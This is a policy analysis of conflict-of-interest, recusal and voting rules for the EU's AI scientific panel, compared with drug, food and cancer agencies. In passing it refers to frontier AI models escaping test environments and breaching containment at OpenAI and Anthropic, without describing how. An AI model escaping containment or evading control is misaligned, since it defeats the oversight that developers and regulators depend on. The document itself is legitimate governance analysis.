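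The UN had set out its general position before the article appeared. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that this helps keep their advice impartial. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. This partly answers the fear that donors could influence a report through the secretariat, but it does not address the possibility that donors also fund members' own research. The resolution sets no fixed consequence for a disclosed conflict, so an acknowledgement by the UN would not in itself require anyone to step aside.

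### How direct the UN panel's links are

The UN panel's most direct links to AI companies are its members' jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta, the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so the members from Microsoft and Google have closer ties to these two companies, the ones in Ahmed's report, than a donor's grant would create. Meta competes with both companies, so its employee might gain from findings against them. All four members would almost certainly be ineligible for the EU's panel, because their employers provide AI systems.

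A grant to a member's institute from someone who has also financed a developer is a weaker link. Its importance depends on the kind of financing. An investor who owns shares in Anthropic gains if the company does well, while a foundation that gave money to OpenAI when it was a charity may have no financial stake in it and may now be one of its critics. In either case, the connection could affect the member's judgement only if she knew and cared about it.

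Donations to the panel itself, whether money or other help, are less closely tied to individual members because they support the panel's work as a whole. The staff who help draft its reports answer to the panel on their content. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four donors the UN names. A donor could still influence the panel by funding only the topics it cared about, so the amounts and conditions of donations matter more than the donors' names. The UN could publish the amounts and conditions without changing the resolution.

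Nothing in the September brief suggests that the panel favoured OpenAI. But a critical finding does not prove that a panel is independent. Someone with a stake in a rival could gain from it, and foundations that fund research on AI risk might welcome it as confirmation that their cause is urgent. In a related criticism of the July report, Tucker and colleagues wrote that its emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

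The EU's panel has no comparable donors, because the Commission provides its secretariat and pays its members for their work on tasks. Foundations can still fund its members through their employers. A member must declare a foundation's grant as research support but does not have to say where the foundation's wealth comes from, so readers may not learn that it holds shares in Anthropic. The member may not know either. The AI Office could check the holdings of the largest AI safety funders and publish the results with the declarations.

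## Hearing conflicted experts without giving them a vote

A panel may need to question experts whose ties disqualify them from every panel. An engineer on OpenAI's security team could explain how a model escapes a test environment better than almost anyone the Commission may appoint. Regulators have therefore created roles in which people with conflicts of interest supply knowledge and others decide. These roles keep much of the expertise that exclusion rules would lose, but the people in them retain some influence. A problem specific to the AI panel is that members who step aside probably still count when it adds up the votes.

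### Witnesses at EMA and EFSA

EMA first looks for experts who satisfy its rules. If only a few people have the knowledge it needs, and their interests would bar or restrict them, it can invite one of them as an expert witness. The witness can testify in writing or in person to a committee, working party or advisory group, but does not join it. A witness who comes in person may attend only while the group is discussing the company's product with the company present. The company may question the witness. The members then deliberate and reach their conclusions without the witness or the company.

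This arrangement would have met part of D & A Pharma's complaint about confidential discussions, because a company can hear an expert witness and respond immediately. But it does much less to protect the public from a witness who favors the company than to protect the company from a hostile one. If a consultant to the company exaggerates a drug's benefits, the company has no reason to object, so the members have to notice the exaggeration themselves, on a subject that few people other than the witness understand.

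EFSA's equivalent is the hearing expert, whom a panel or working group invites to present specific information or expertise. Hearing experts may speak but have no part in EFSA's decisions. Observers may attend a meeting but not join the discussion or present data. A chemist who works for a sweetener company cannot join any panel because of that job, but can still explain to one how the company makes its product. EFSA publishes hearing experts' declarations of interests, but Economisti Associati found that the agency collected them mainly for transparency and did not screen them.

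The lack of screening is defensible because the speaker's role is the same whatever the declaration contains. But it leaves members to judge for themselves how far to trust the speaker. In the coin-jar experiment, people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest discounted the advice too little.

Companies want more chances to speak. In its *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025), FEFANA asked EFSA to hold more technical hearings and to offer one consistently when it starts to assess a new product or reassess an existing one, so that applicants could answer experts' questions directly. Panel members can easily allow for the interest of an employee who openly speaks for her company. They need to be more careful with a professor who advises the same company, because listeners may take her for a neutral authority.

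### Waivers and invited specialists

A waiver lets a conflicted expert do much more than testify. When EFSA finds no suitable alternative, it may let the expert contribute to a working group, which prepares drafts for a panel, or to a peer review meeting on a pesticide. EFSA publishes each waiver and bars the expert from serving as the group's chair, vice-chair or rapporteur. A current industry job or investment rules out a waiver, so the sweetener chemist could only be a hearing expert.

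These limits restrict the expert's title more than her influence. She can argue for a point over several meetings and write parts of the text, and the panel that later adopts the opinion may never learn what persuaded the working group. EFSA seldom takes this risk. According to Economisti Associati, it granted waivers for about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022. At that rate, the 3,089 declarations from 2025 would have led to about six waivers.

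The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, instead restricts which sections conflicted experts can work on. Its working groups of scientists judge how strong the evidence is that something, such as a pesticide or processed meat, causes cancer, and IARC publishes their judgements in its *Monographs* series. The preamble to the series allows IARC to invite a limited number of specialists who have critical knowledge but also a conflict of interest. These specialists join the discussions and can help with background sections, such as the one on how people are exposed to the substance. They may not draft anything that describes or interprets the cancer data, and they take no part in the evaluation.

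The invited specialist role has not protected IARC from criticism. The invited specialist at its 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate worked part-time for an American environmental group. The working group classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and he later became a paid expert for lawyers suing its maker, Monsanto. Defenders of glyphosate have used his presence to attack the classification, although he had no vote on it.

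| Role | May see | May say | May draft | May vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA expert witness | The part of the meeting that the company attends | Testimony and answers to questions | Only written testimony | No |
| EFSA hearing expert | Meetings to which a scientific group invites them | Specific information and expertise | No | No |
| EFSA expert with a waiver | The work of one working group or peer review meeting | Anything under discussion there | Yes, but not as rapporteur | Not on the panel that adopts the opinion |
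| IARC invited specialist | The working group's discussions | Anything in those discussions | Sections without cancer data | No |
| AI panel member with a conflict | Officials may close some meetings | Officials may bar discussion of an item | Officials may bar drafting | Officials may bar a vote on an item |

An EU body that adopted IARC's invited specialist role would take a legal risk in any case about a named company. In the Hopveus case, the Court of Justice objected to conflicted experts because they could influence colleagues during the discussion, and an invited specialist could do the same. EMA's witness role is safer because the witness leaves before the discussion starts.

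### What the AI panel can do

Officials can combine the restrictions in the table's last row as they like. For example, under the European Commission's guidance they may let a member discuss an item but not vote on it. The panel would still benefit from her knowledge, but for the reason the Court gave, this would be a poor choice when the item concerns a developer she has ties to or one of its rivals.

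Choosing another rapporteur is a milder measure, since the member with the conflict keeps her vote and her place in the discussion. The European Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, but its regulation also lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative, without an appointment. A member with shares in one developer could therefore draft an alert about another unless her drafting had already been restricted.

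The regulation lets the panel hold thematic hearings to gather evidence from outside stakeholders for its tasks and alerts. Three members can request a hearing, but the chair decides whether to ask the secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the conclusions were. It does not have to open the hearing to the public or publish what each person said, and the regulation does not require participants to declare their interests.

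This is now the only formal way for the panel to hear a developer's current employees. It would work well for general subjects, such as how companies isolate the systems on which they test models, but badly for the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because engineers will not describe a weakness in their company's defences if the Commission might publish a summary. A closed session like EMA's, with the option of written testimony, would suit such cases better, and the panel could ask the AI Office to arrange one.

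The panel also lacks a clear way to question a member who has recused herself. If the researcher with OpenAI shares were a member, she would leave the room when the panel turned to OpenAI. Her colleagues would lose her advice on the company she knows best, although an outsider with the same shares could speak about it at a hearing. The panel's rules of procedure could allow a recused member to answer written questions, and the panel could keep her answers on file for OpenAI to see if it later challenged a decision.

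### How recusal can block an alert

An alert needs 31 votes on the full panel of 60. If 20 members step aside but still count toward the total, 31 of the remaining 40 must agree, or 77.5%. The table shows how this share rises as more members step aside, and how many votes would make a majority of those who remain.

| Members who step aside | Votes needed if they still count | Share of remaining members | Votes needed if they do not count |
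|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 of 60 | 52% | 31 |
| 10 | 31 of 50 | 62% | 26 |
| 20 | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 21 |
| 25 | 31 of 35 | 89% | 18 |
| 29 | 31 of 31 | 100% | 16 |
| 30 | Impossible | – | 16 |

Recusals help opponents of an alert the most. When all 60 members vote, 30 must withhold support to block an alert, but after 20 recusals, ten are enough. Recusals have less effect on requests for a developer's data, which need only 20 supporters, or half of the remaining 40 members.

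Twenty recusals would be a lot. If only the two former OpenAI employees and the two founders of evaluation organisations stepped aside, an alert would need 31 of 56 votes, or 55%. The number of recusals would rise sharply if the Commission treated all leading models as rivals, as the Hopveus judgment suggests it should, and also counted company support to a member's university. Many academics would then have to stay out of every case about a leading developer.

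A developer could exploit this by spreading small grants or free computing credits across members' universities to disqualify potential supporters of an alert from voting. Companies in legal disputes sometimes do something similar, consulting several leading law firms so that none of them can act for the other side. Counting only support for a member's own work as a conflict, as EMA does, would make this harder.

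The panel's rules of procedure should specify whether recused members count. Under the regulation, the panel must adopt these rules by simple majority, in agreement with the secretariat, and the secretariat must publish them without undue delay. But the European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations and not to any rules of procedure. The Commission's account of the 23 November meeting does not mention them either. Uuk reported that the separate Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November.

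When the panel's rules appear, the part on voting will need careful reading because it must also cover a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless enough members object by a deadline. Recused members could then distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose the panel counted 31 silent members as a majority in favour. If 20 members had recused themselves and therefore said nothing, an alert would pass with the silent consent of only 11 of the other 40.

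Rules of procedure may not be enough to fix the ordinary vote. The panel can add more specific procedures, but the regulation requires at least a majority of the members, so a developer could challenge an alert that passed with 21 votes on a panel of 60. The panel also cannot fill the empty seats for a single vote, because members may not delegate their responsibilities and the Commission's reserve list is for replacing people who leave. EMA's committees, by contrast, have alternates.

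The Commission could solve the problem by amending the regulation to exclude recused members when calculating the majority. The EU treaties contain a precedent. When governments vote on whether a member state is at clear risk of seriously breaching the Union's values, that state does not vote, and the majority is calculated without it. Under the same method, 21 of 40 eligible members could issue an alert. To prevent a very small group from acting for the whole panel, the Commission could also require at least 20 votes in favour, the number already needed for a data request. With 30 recusals, an alert would then need 20 of the remaining 30 votes, which is demanding but possible.

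### How influence survives without a vote

A witness can shape a decision by determining what the panel discusses. If the panel asks a developer's engineer why a model escaped its test environment, she might accurately describe one badly configured server. The members might then discuss only server settings and never ask whether the company should have run the test at all. When few others have her knowledge, the panel needs her more and is less able to notice what she has left out.

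To reduce this risk, panels should ask conflicted experts for facts and leave judgements about the remaining risk to panel members. A developer's engineer can tell the panel which logs the company keeps, who approves a dangerous test and which internal document records the approval. The AI Office can check these answers by demanding the documents, but it cannot check her opinion that the remaining risk is small. A witness with ties to a rival may also expose a misleading answer, but only when the two companies' interests differ, and developers are likely to agree on questions such as how strict the tests should be.

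Confidentiality limits what a witness can contribute. Before the rapporteur and two contributors see a developer's data, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will protect it. A former security engineer at a hearing doesn't have this access, so she cannot see records she could interpret better than anyone on the panel. The rapporteur could ask her what a complete set of containment logs normally contains, then compare her answer with the developer's file.

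A panel with no conflicted members would still depend on developers, because they hold the evidence. For example, nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic has a full record of the times their models breached containment. The Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Act also lets the Commission fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That gives companies a good reason to be accurate, but officials can punish an omission only if they discover it.

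Former employees are useful to the panel despite their ties. Someone who knows that a developer records every outgoing connection from its test servers can tell the panel that a reply without those records is incomplete. If the panel refused to hear such people, it would have to rely on current staff and lawyers chosen by the company.

### The case for accepting the risk

EFSA's experience supports keeping such roles. After it tightened its rules in 2017, it had increasing difficulty finding experts with the knowledge it needed, especially in fields where private money drives innovation. Economisti Associati took EFSA's growing use of hearing experts as one sign of this difficulty. Frontier AI depends on private money more than almost any field EFSA covers, so the AI panel can expect the same difficulty.

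On the American drug committees, members with ties tended to have stronger records, but their votes rarely decided the result. A panel that hears such experts without giving them a vote should therefore lose little. However, some of the benefit of expertise comes from long discussion among colleagues, and a witness who leaves after an hour cannot correct a misunderstanding that arises later. Written follow-up questions would recover part of this benefit.

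Strict critics of industry influence could accept conflicted experts as witnesses. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) urged the Commission to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest in the panel. Hearing a witness who never becomes a member is compatible with that demand, provided that the panel publishes her interests and excludes her from its deliberations. The same critics would have more reason to object to an EFSA-style waiver, which would let a conflicted person help write the draft.

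It is less certain that the best people would agree to serve as witnesses. They would give up time and draw attention to their ties without the status or the partial control over the outcome that a panel seat brings. Regulators are still looking for better arrangements. In 2024 EMA's executive director, Emer Cooke, said the agency was "exploring different options" for managing outside experts' conflicts, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA To Test New Ways Of Managing Conflicts Of Interest*.

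Economisti Associati proposed one such arrangement for EFSA. Hearing experts without industry jobs or shares could give fuller advice, including in writing and during discussions, based on their own declaration that they had no conflict. They would not take a prominent role, other scientists would review their contributions, and EFSA would check random declarations and punish false ones. Current industry employees and shareholders would keep the narrower role that hearing experts have now.

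On the AI panel, a former developer employee who had sold all her shares could take the wider role, while a colleague who still held equity would only answer questions. The wider role would suit general work, such as designing a test for containment failures. In a case against a named developer, both should leave before the discussion begins.

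## Choosing a set of rules for an AI risk panel

A panel's independence rules all apply to the same small group of experts, so their exclusions add up. Regulators usually debate the rules one at a time, when each seems to exclude an acceptable number of people. An invented pool of specialists illustrates the combined effect, but its numbers are not estimates.

### What each rule costs

Suppose 300 people know enough about advanced AI to sit on a risk panel. Of these, 180 work for developers, and each of the other 120 has at most one tie to a developer.

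| Rule | People it removes | People left |
|---|---|---|
| No current job at a developer | 180 | 120 |
| No shares in a developer | 24 | 96 |
| Two-year cooling-off period | 18 | 78 |
| No employer with developer contracts | 30 | 48 |

The remaining 48 experts could not fill 60 seats even if all of them accepted. They average six for each of the eight fields in the Commission's call, but some fields would have far fewer. If 40 of the 300 specialised in developers' own security and 35 of those worked for developers, the ban on jobs with developers would leave five. If two of the five held shares and two had left a developer last year, the panel would have one member who understood the summer's containment failures well.

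The last three rules together exclude 72 people, who could all still be witnesses. They would probably speak more freely than the 180, because no developer employs them.

The Commission's current rules roughly match the table's top row, but also exclude people with contracts of their own. The actual pool of experts under those rules was large enough to fill 60 seats.

### Which rule matters most

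The ban on current jobs at AI developers excludes by far the most people, but few critics of the AI panel want to relax it. The debate is about the other three rules, and changing one assumption at a time shows the effect of each rule.

| One change to the example | People left |
|---|---|
| No change | 48 |
| No ban on shares | 72 |
| No cooling-off period | 66 |
| No rule on employers' contracts | 78 |
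| Cooling-off lasts one year, which readmits nine people | 57 |
| Shareholders may sell, and 16 of the 24 do | 64 |
| The employer rule covers only employers that depend on developers, and 20 of the 30 people pass | 68 |
| Developers employ 150 of the 300, with other ties in proportion | 60 |

The rule on employers' contracts excludes the most experts, many of whom have only weak ties to developers. Limiting it to employers that depend on developers' fees makes most of the excluded experts eligible again.

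The share ban excludes fewer experts than it seems to, because an expert can often sell her shares but can't undo a past job. The ban is harder to apply to the eight people in the example who cannot sell.

Some experts have more than one tie to a developer, which changes the totals again. A researcher who left OpenAI eighteen months ago and still holds shares is excluded by both the share ban and the cooling-off period. If half of the 24 shareholders had left recently, dropping the share ban alone would readmit only 12 people, because the cooling-off period would still exclude the other 12. A regulator that wanted recent leavers with shares as members would have to relax both rules.

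The nationality quota could keep more experts off the panel than any of these rules. Nationals of the 30 European countries must hold four-fifths of the seats, so a full panel of 60 needs 48 of them. If half the pool were European, the strictest rules would leave 24 Europeans, who could sit with at most six others, for a panel of 30. With the same split, filling all 60 seats would take a pool of at least 96, the number left after the share ban but before the other two rules. The European Commission would have to amend its regulation to change the quota, but it can choose a panel smaller than the maximum of 60. It sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.

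### Strict membership with many witnesses

A strict panel would apply all four rules and hear the experts they exclude as witnesses. Suppose 40 of the 48 agreed to serve and enough of them were European to meet the quota. Almost nobody would have to step aside, so an alert would need 21 of 40 votes, and companies would have few grounds to challenge a member's independence. A body that mostly decides cases against named companies has good reason to choose this design.

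A group of European experts worked in a similar way. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) is a set of policy proposals written between May and September without money from any company, government or EU institution. A few industry experts commented on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors were free to ignore their comments. This is some evidence that industry experts will help even if they have no part in the decision, at least when the result imposes nothing on their employers.

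The members of a strict panel would know developers' systems mostly secondhand and might not know what to ask. The Commission can partly make up for this, since it may interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). Neither route helps much with general questions, such as which safeguards a good test environment should have, because these don't involve a specific investigation or any wrongdoing to report.

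### Broad membership with recusal by company

A broad panel would bar only current employees of developers, and members with other ties would step aside when the panel discussed the company they were tied to. If 60 members were drawn from the 120 in proportion to the size of each group, the panel would include 12 shareholders, nine people who recently left a developer, 15 whose employers have developer contracts, and 24 with no tie.

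Such a panel would keep its best-informed members involved in most of its work. A member who once ran a developer's tests could correct colleagues' mistakes whenever they arose, whereas a witness would be present only briefly. Members with ties to different companies might also notice what the others left out. The design suits a body that reviews research and doesn't impose penalties, such as the UN's AI panel, which goes further and includes four people who work for large American technology companies. Even there, recusal can't solve everything, because employees who are afraid of their managers may hold back on general questions as well as on questions about their own company. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

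Recusal works better in medicine because experts' ties are to different products, so each tie affects only some cases. If 36 members of a drug committee each had a tie to one drug, and those drugs were spread over 100 conditions, the committee would lose less than one member to recusal in an average case.

If the AI panel also had 36 members with ties, spread evenly over five leading developers, about seven would step aside in each case. An alert would then need 31 of the remaining 53 votes, or 58%, which the panel could reach. But the leading models compete at almost every task, and after the Hopveus judgment the Commission would take a legal risk by ignoring ties to rivals. If a tie to one developer counted in cases about all five, all 36 would step aside every time. The other 24 could not produce 31 votes, so the panel could never issue an alert about a leading model.

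Because the market is small, an academic who tests models for a living will also probably have worked for several of the five developers. If each of the 36 experts had ties to two developers, about 14 would step aside in each case, even if the Commission ignored ties to rival developers.

The Commission could try to define rivalry more narrowly. An alert about a weakness that all developers share, such as poor monitoring of AI agents, would give no company an advantage, so a tie to a rival might matter less. But officials would have to decide whether an alert was of this kind before anyone had investigated it, and a court could disagree years later.

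### Strictness that rises with the task

A third design, a graded panel, would admit some members with ties and limit what they work on.

| Work | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Test methods, benchmarks and research briefings | Every member, with interests declared |
| Advice that affects all developers, such as which models belong in the systemic-risk class | Members with no shares in a developer and no income from one |
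| Anything about a named company, including questions, data requests, alerts and advice on measures | Members who pass all four rules |

The graded panel is strictest where a company can sue and where money is most likely to sway someone. It uses scarce experts where these risks are lower. Owning shares matters in the middle row because the advice there can help every developer at once. Questions to named companies, such as those the panel contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic, belong in the bottom row.

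The fewer members with ties a panel has, the more easily it can issue an alert, because the regulation requires a majority of all seats, including those of members who cannot vote. If 36 members pass all four rules and 24 do not, an alert needs 31 of the 36 eligible votes, or 86%. If the panel instead has only nine members with ties, chosen for fields such as developers' security, it has 45 seats and an alert needs 23 of the 36 votes, or 64%. Appointing the smaller panel would not require a change in the law.

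Work in one row can affect work in another. A member with shares in a developer might help write a containment test that the AI Office later uses in a case against that developer or a rival. She would have helped set the pass mark even though she took no part in the case. To prevent this, members who pass all four rules could approve each test before the AI Office uses it on a named company's model.

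| | Strict panel | Broad panel | Graded panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, and those with no tie | 40, all without ties | 60, of whom 24 have no tie | 45, of whom 36 have no tie |
| Share of eligible votes an alert needs | 53% | 58%, or impossible if ties to rivals count | 64% |
| Former insiders | Witnesses only | Members, except in some cases | Members for general work, witnesses in cases |
| Main weakness | Second-hand knowledge of developers | Too few eligible voters | Ties can influence a case through earlier general work |

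The graded design fits the AI panel best because its members do both general work and casework. It would also require the least change to the present rules, since the European Commission can already restrict what a member with a conflict works on. But the Commission has no published table, like those of EFSA and EMA, that shows members and companies in advance which interests rule out which work. It would also have to check how many of the present 60 members could vote in a case. If fewer than 31 could, the panel would be unable to act until the regulation changed.

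### Ways to enlarge the pool

All three designs become easier with more independent specialists. Relaxing a rule adds people immediately, but it admits people with ties to AI developers. Other ways of adding panelists are slower but avoid those ties.

The simplest option is to pay panel members a retainer. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it, although alerts are the panel's strongest power. In return for a retainer, the Commission could ask more of members, such as giving up consultancies for the whole industry and selling their shares. At an illustrative rate of €20,000 a year, 60 retainers would cost €1.2 million. That might persuade an academic to turn down a testing contract, but it would not persuade many people to leave a developer, where shares can be worth far more than a salary.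 Anyone who did leave would have to wait for the cooling-off period to end before joining the panel. In the example, moving 30 people out of developers' jobs adds only 12 to the final pool, and adds none for two years if all of them have just left.

Public computing power would help researchers who now rely on computing credits from developers. The clearest example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so its researchers can run large experiments without asking a company for computing power.

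The UK is also building public capacity that depends partly on developers. In October 2026 the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. At face value, the credits could make up two-thirds of the lab's resources. A ceiling like EFSA's, which counts only money, would put the companies' share at zero. The credits do little harm to the lab's own work, because it looks for pathogens and does not evaluate its donors. But a scientist from the lab who joined a panel on AI risk would have a large tie to both companies.

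Experts with access to models can learn skills that they cannot learn from published papers. AISI tests leading models before their release, describes its work with the companies as close collaboration, and has deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement. Such arrangements give its staff current knowledge, but they work best while the companies are content with them. In the EU, the Commission has the legal power to demand access to models and appoint outside experts to evaluate them. An academic appointed this way would gain hands-on experience of a frontier model while working for the Commission. Rotating the work among many people would also train candidates for the Commission's next panel.

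Permanent government staff would add the most in the long run. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the October package included another £120 million for it. *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for the institute's red team, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. Twenty salaries at the top of that range would cost £2.9 million a year, under 5% of the institute's annual funding. The institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

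The EU has fewer people for a larger legal task. At the end of July, ChinaTechNews reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be mostly the same people as the 36 Stan had just counted in the office's evaluation unit, in which case the unit barely grew. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

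A full-time official has no outside clients, and her employer can require her to sell her shares. She also keeps her knowledge current by testing models every week. If she later moves to a university, she passes all four rules, so a public institute can supply future panel members. Suppose 15 of AISI's technical staff left each year and five of them became academics. After four years, the hypothetical pool would grow from 48 to 68. If most of those who left joined developers instead, the public would be paying to train the industry's staff.

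Permanent staff need independence rules too. AISI says its technical staff come partly from leading industry laboratories, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. The public bodies also recruit from one another. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, sits on both AISI's advisory board and the EU's panel. Sharing advisers makes two bodies less able to check each other's conclusions.

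### Who applies the rule

Officials can also misuse a good rule. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the government on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence.

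The committee's own records offered little support for this. Genevieve Kanter, who had earlier studied the FDA's committees under the name Pham-Kanter, published an analysis of the records with colleagues in the medical journal JAMA that August. The share of members reporting a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts were research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members had reported personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or royalties.

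Critics could also cite the health department's inspector general, who found in 2009 that 97% of the disclosure forms from outside advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency this committee serves, had at least one omission. That was a serious failure of checking, but forms from 2007 could not show that 17 particular people were unfit in 2025. An omission also need not hide a conflict, as the errors that EFSA and EMA find every year show.

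Kennedy named eight new members two days later. Reuters reported that two of them had been paid experts in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. A rule that counts payment from either side as an interest, as EFSA's counts payment from campaign groups, would have required the same scrutiny of those fees as of a company's grants.

The dismissal exposes a weakness that a stricter definition of a conflict would make worse, because an official could remove more members while claiming to enforce it. In the invented pool, 72 of the 120 people without a developer job have some tie, so an official who disliked a broad panel's advice could find a reason to remove more than half of its members.

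The European Commission's regulation on the AI panel protects members better in some respects. It allows individual experts to be dismissed if they no longer meet the conditions, but has no provision for removing the whole panel. Replacements must come from the reserve list or, where necessary, a new call for candidates, which makes it harder to appoint allies quickly.

Other parts of the arrangement are weak. The AI Office receives the alerts, can dismiss members for breaking the independence rules, and helps run the secretariat that identifies conflicts. A small office reluctant to take on a large American company could therefore receive an alert about that company and also judge whether the alert's author had a conflict. The Commission's call also lets it dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively", a vague ground that the regulation does not contain. Neither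 text gives members the right to reply or appeal that EMA's procedure gives.

Pressure might also come from outside. ChinaTechNews reported that President Trump was already angry about the EU's antitrust fines on American companies when enforcement of the AI Act began. A company under investigation would also gain from any doubt about the panel. Officials would find it easier to resist a demand to remove a member if they could show a signed assessment for each one.

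The people above the panel also have interests. In June 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's choice of an AI envoy raised conflict-of-interest questions, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). The panel's rules do not apply to such a post.

The Commission could hand disputed cases to someone outside the AI Office, such as an ethics adviser who has no part in enforcement. It could also publish a short decision each time it restricts, clears or dismisses a member, stating the interest, the task and the reason. Publishing clearances matters as much as publishing dismissals, because once the Commission has accepted a member's past consulting work in writing, a later official who wants to remove her for it will have to explain what changed.
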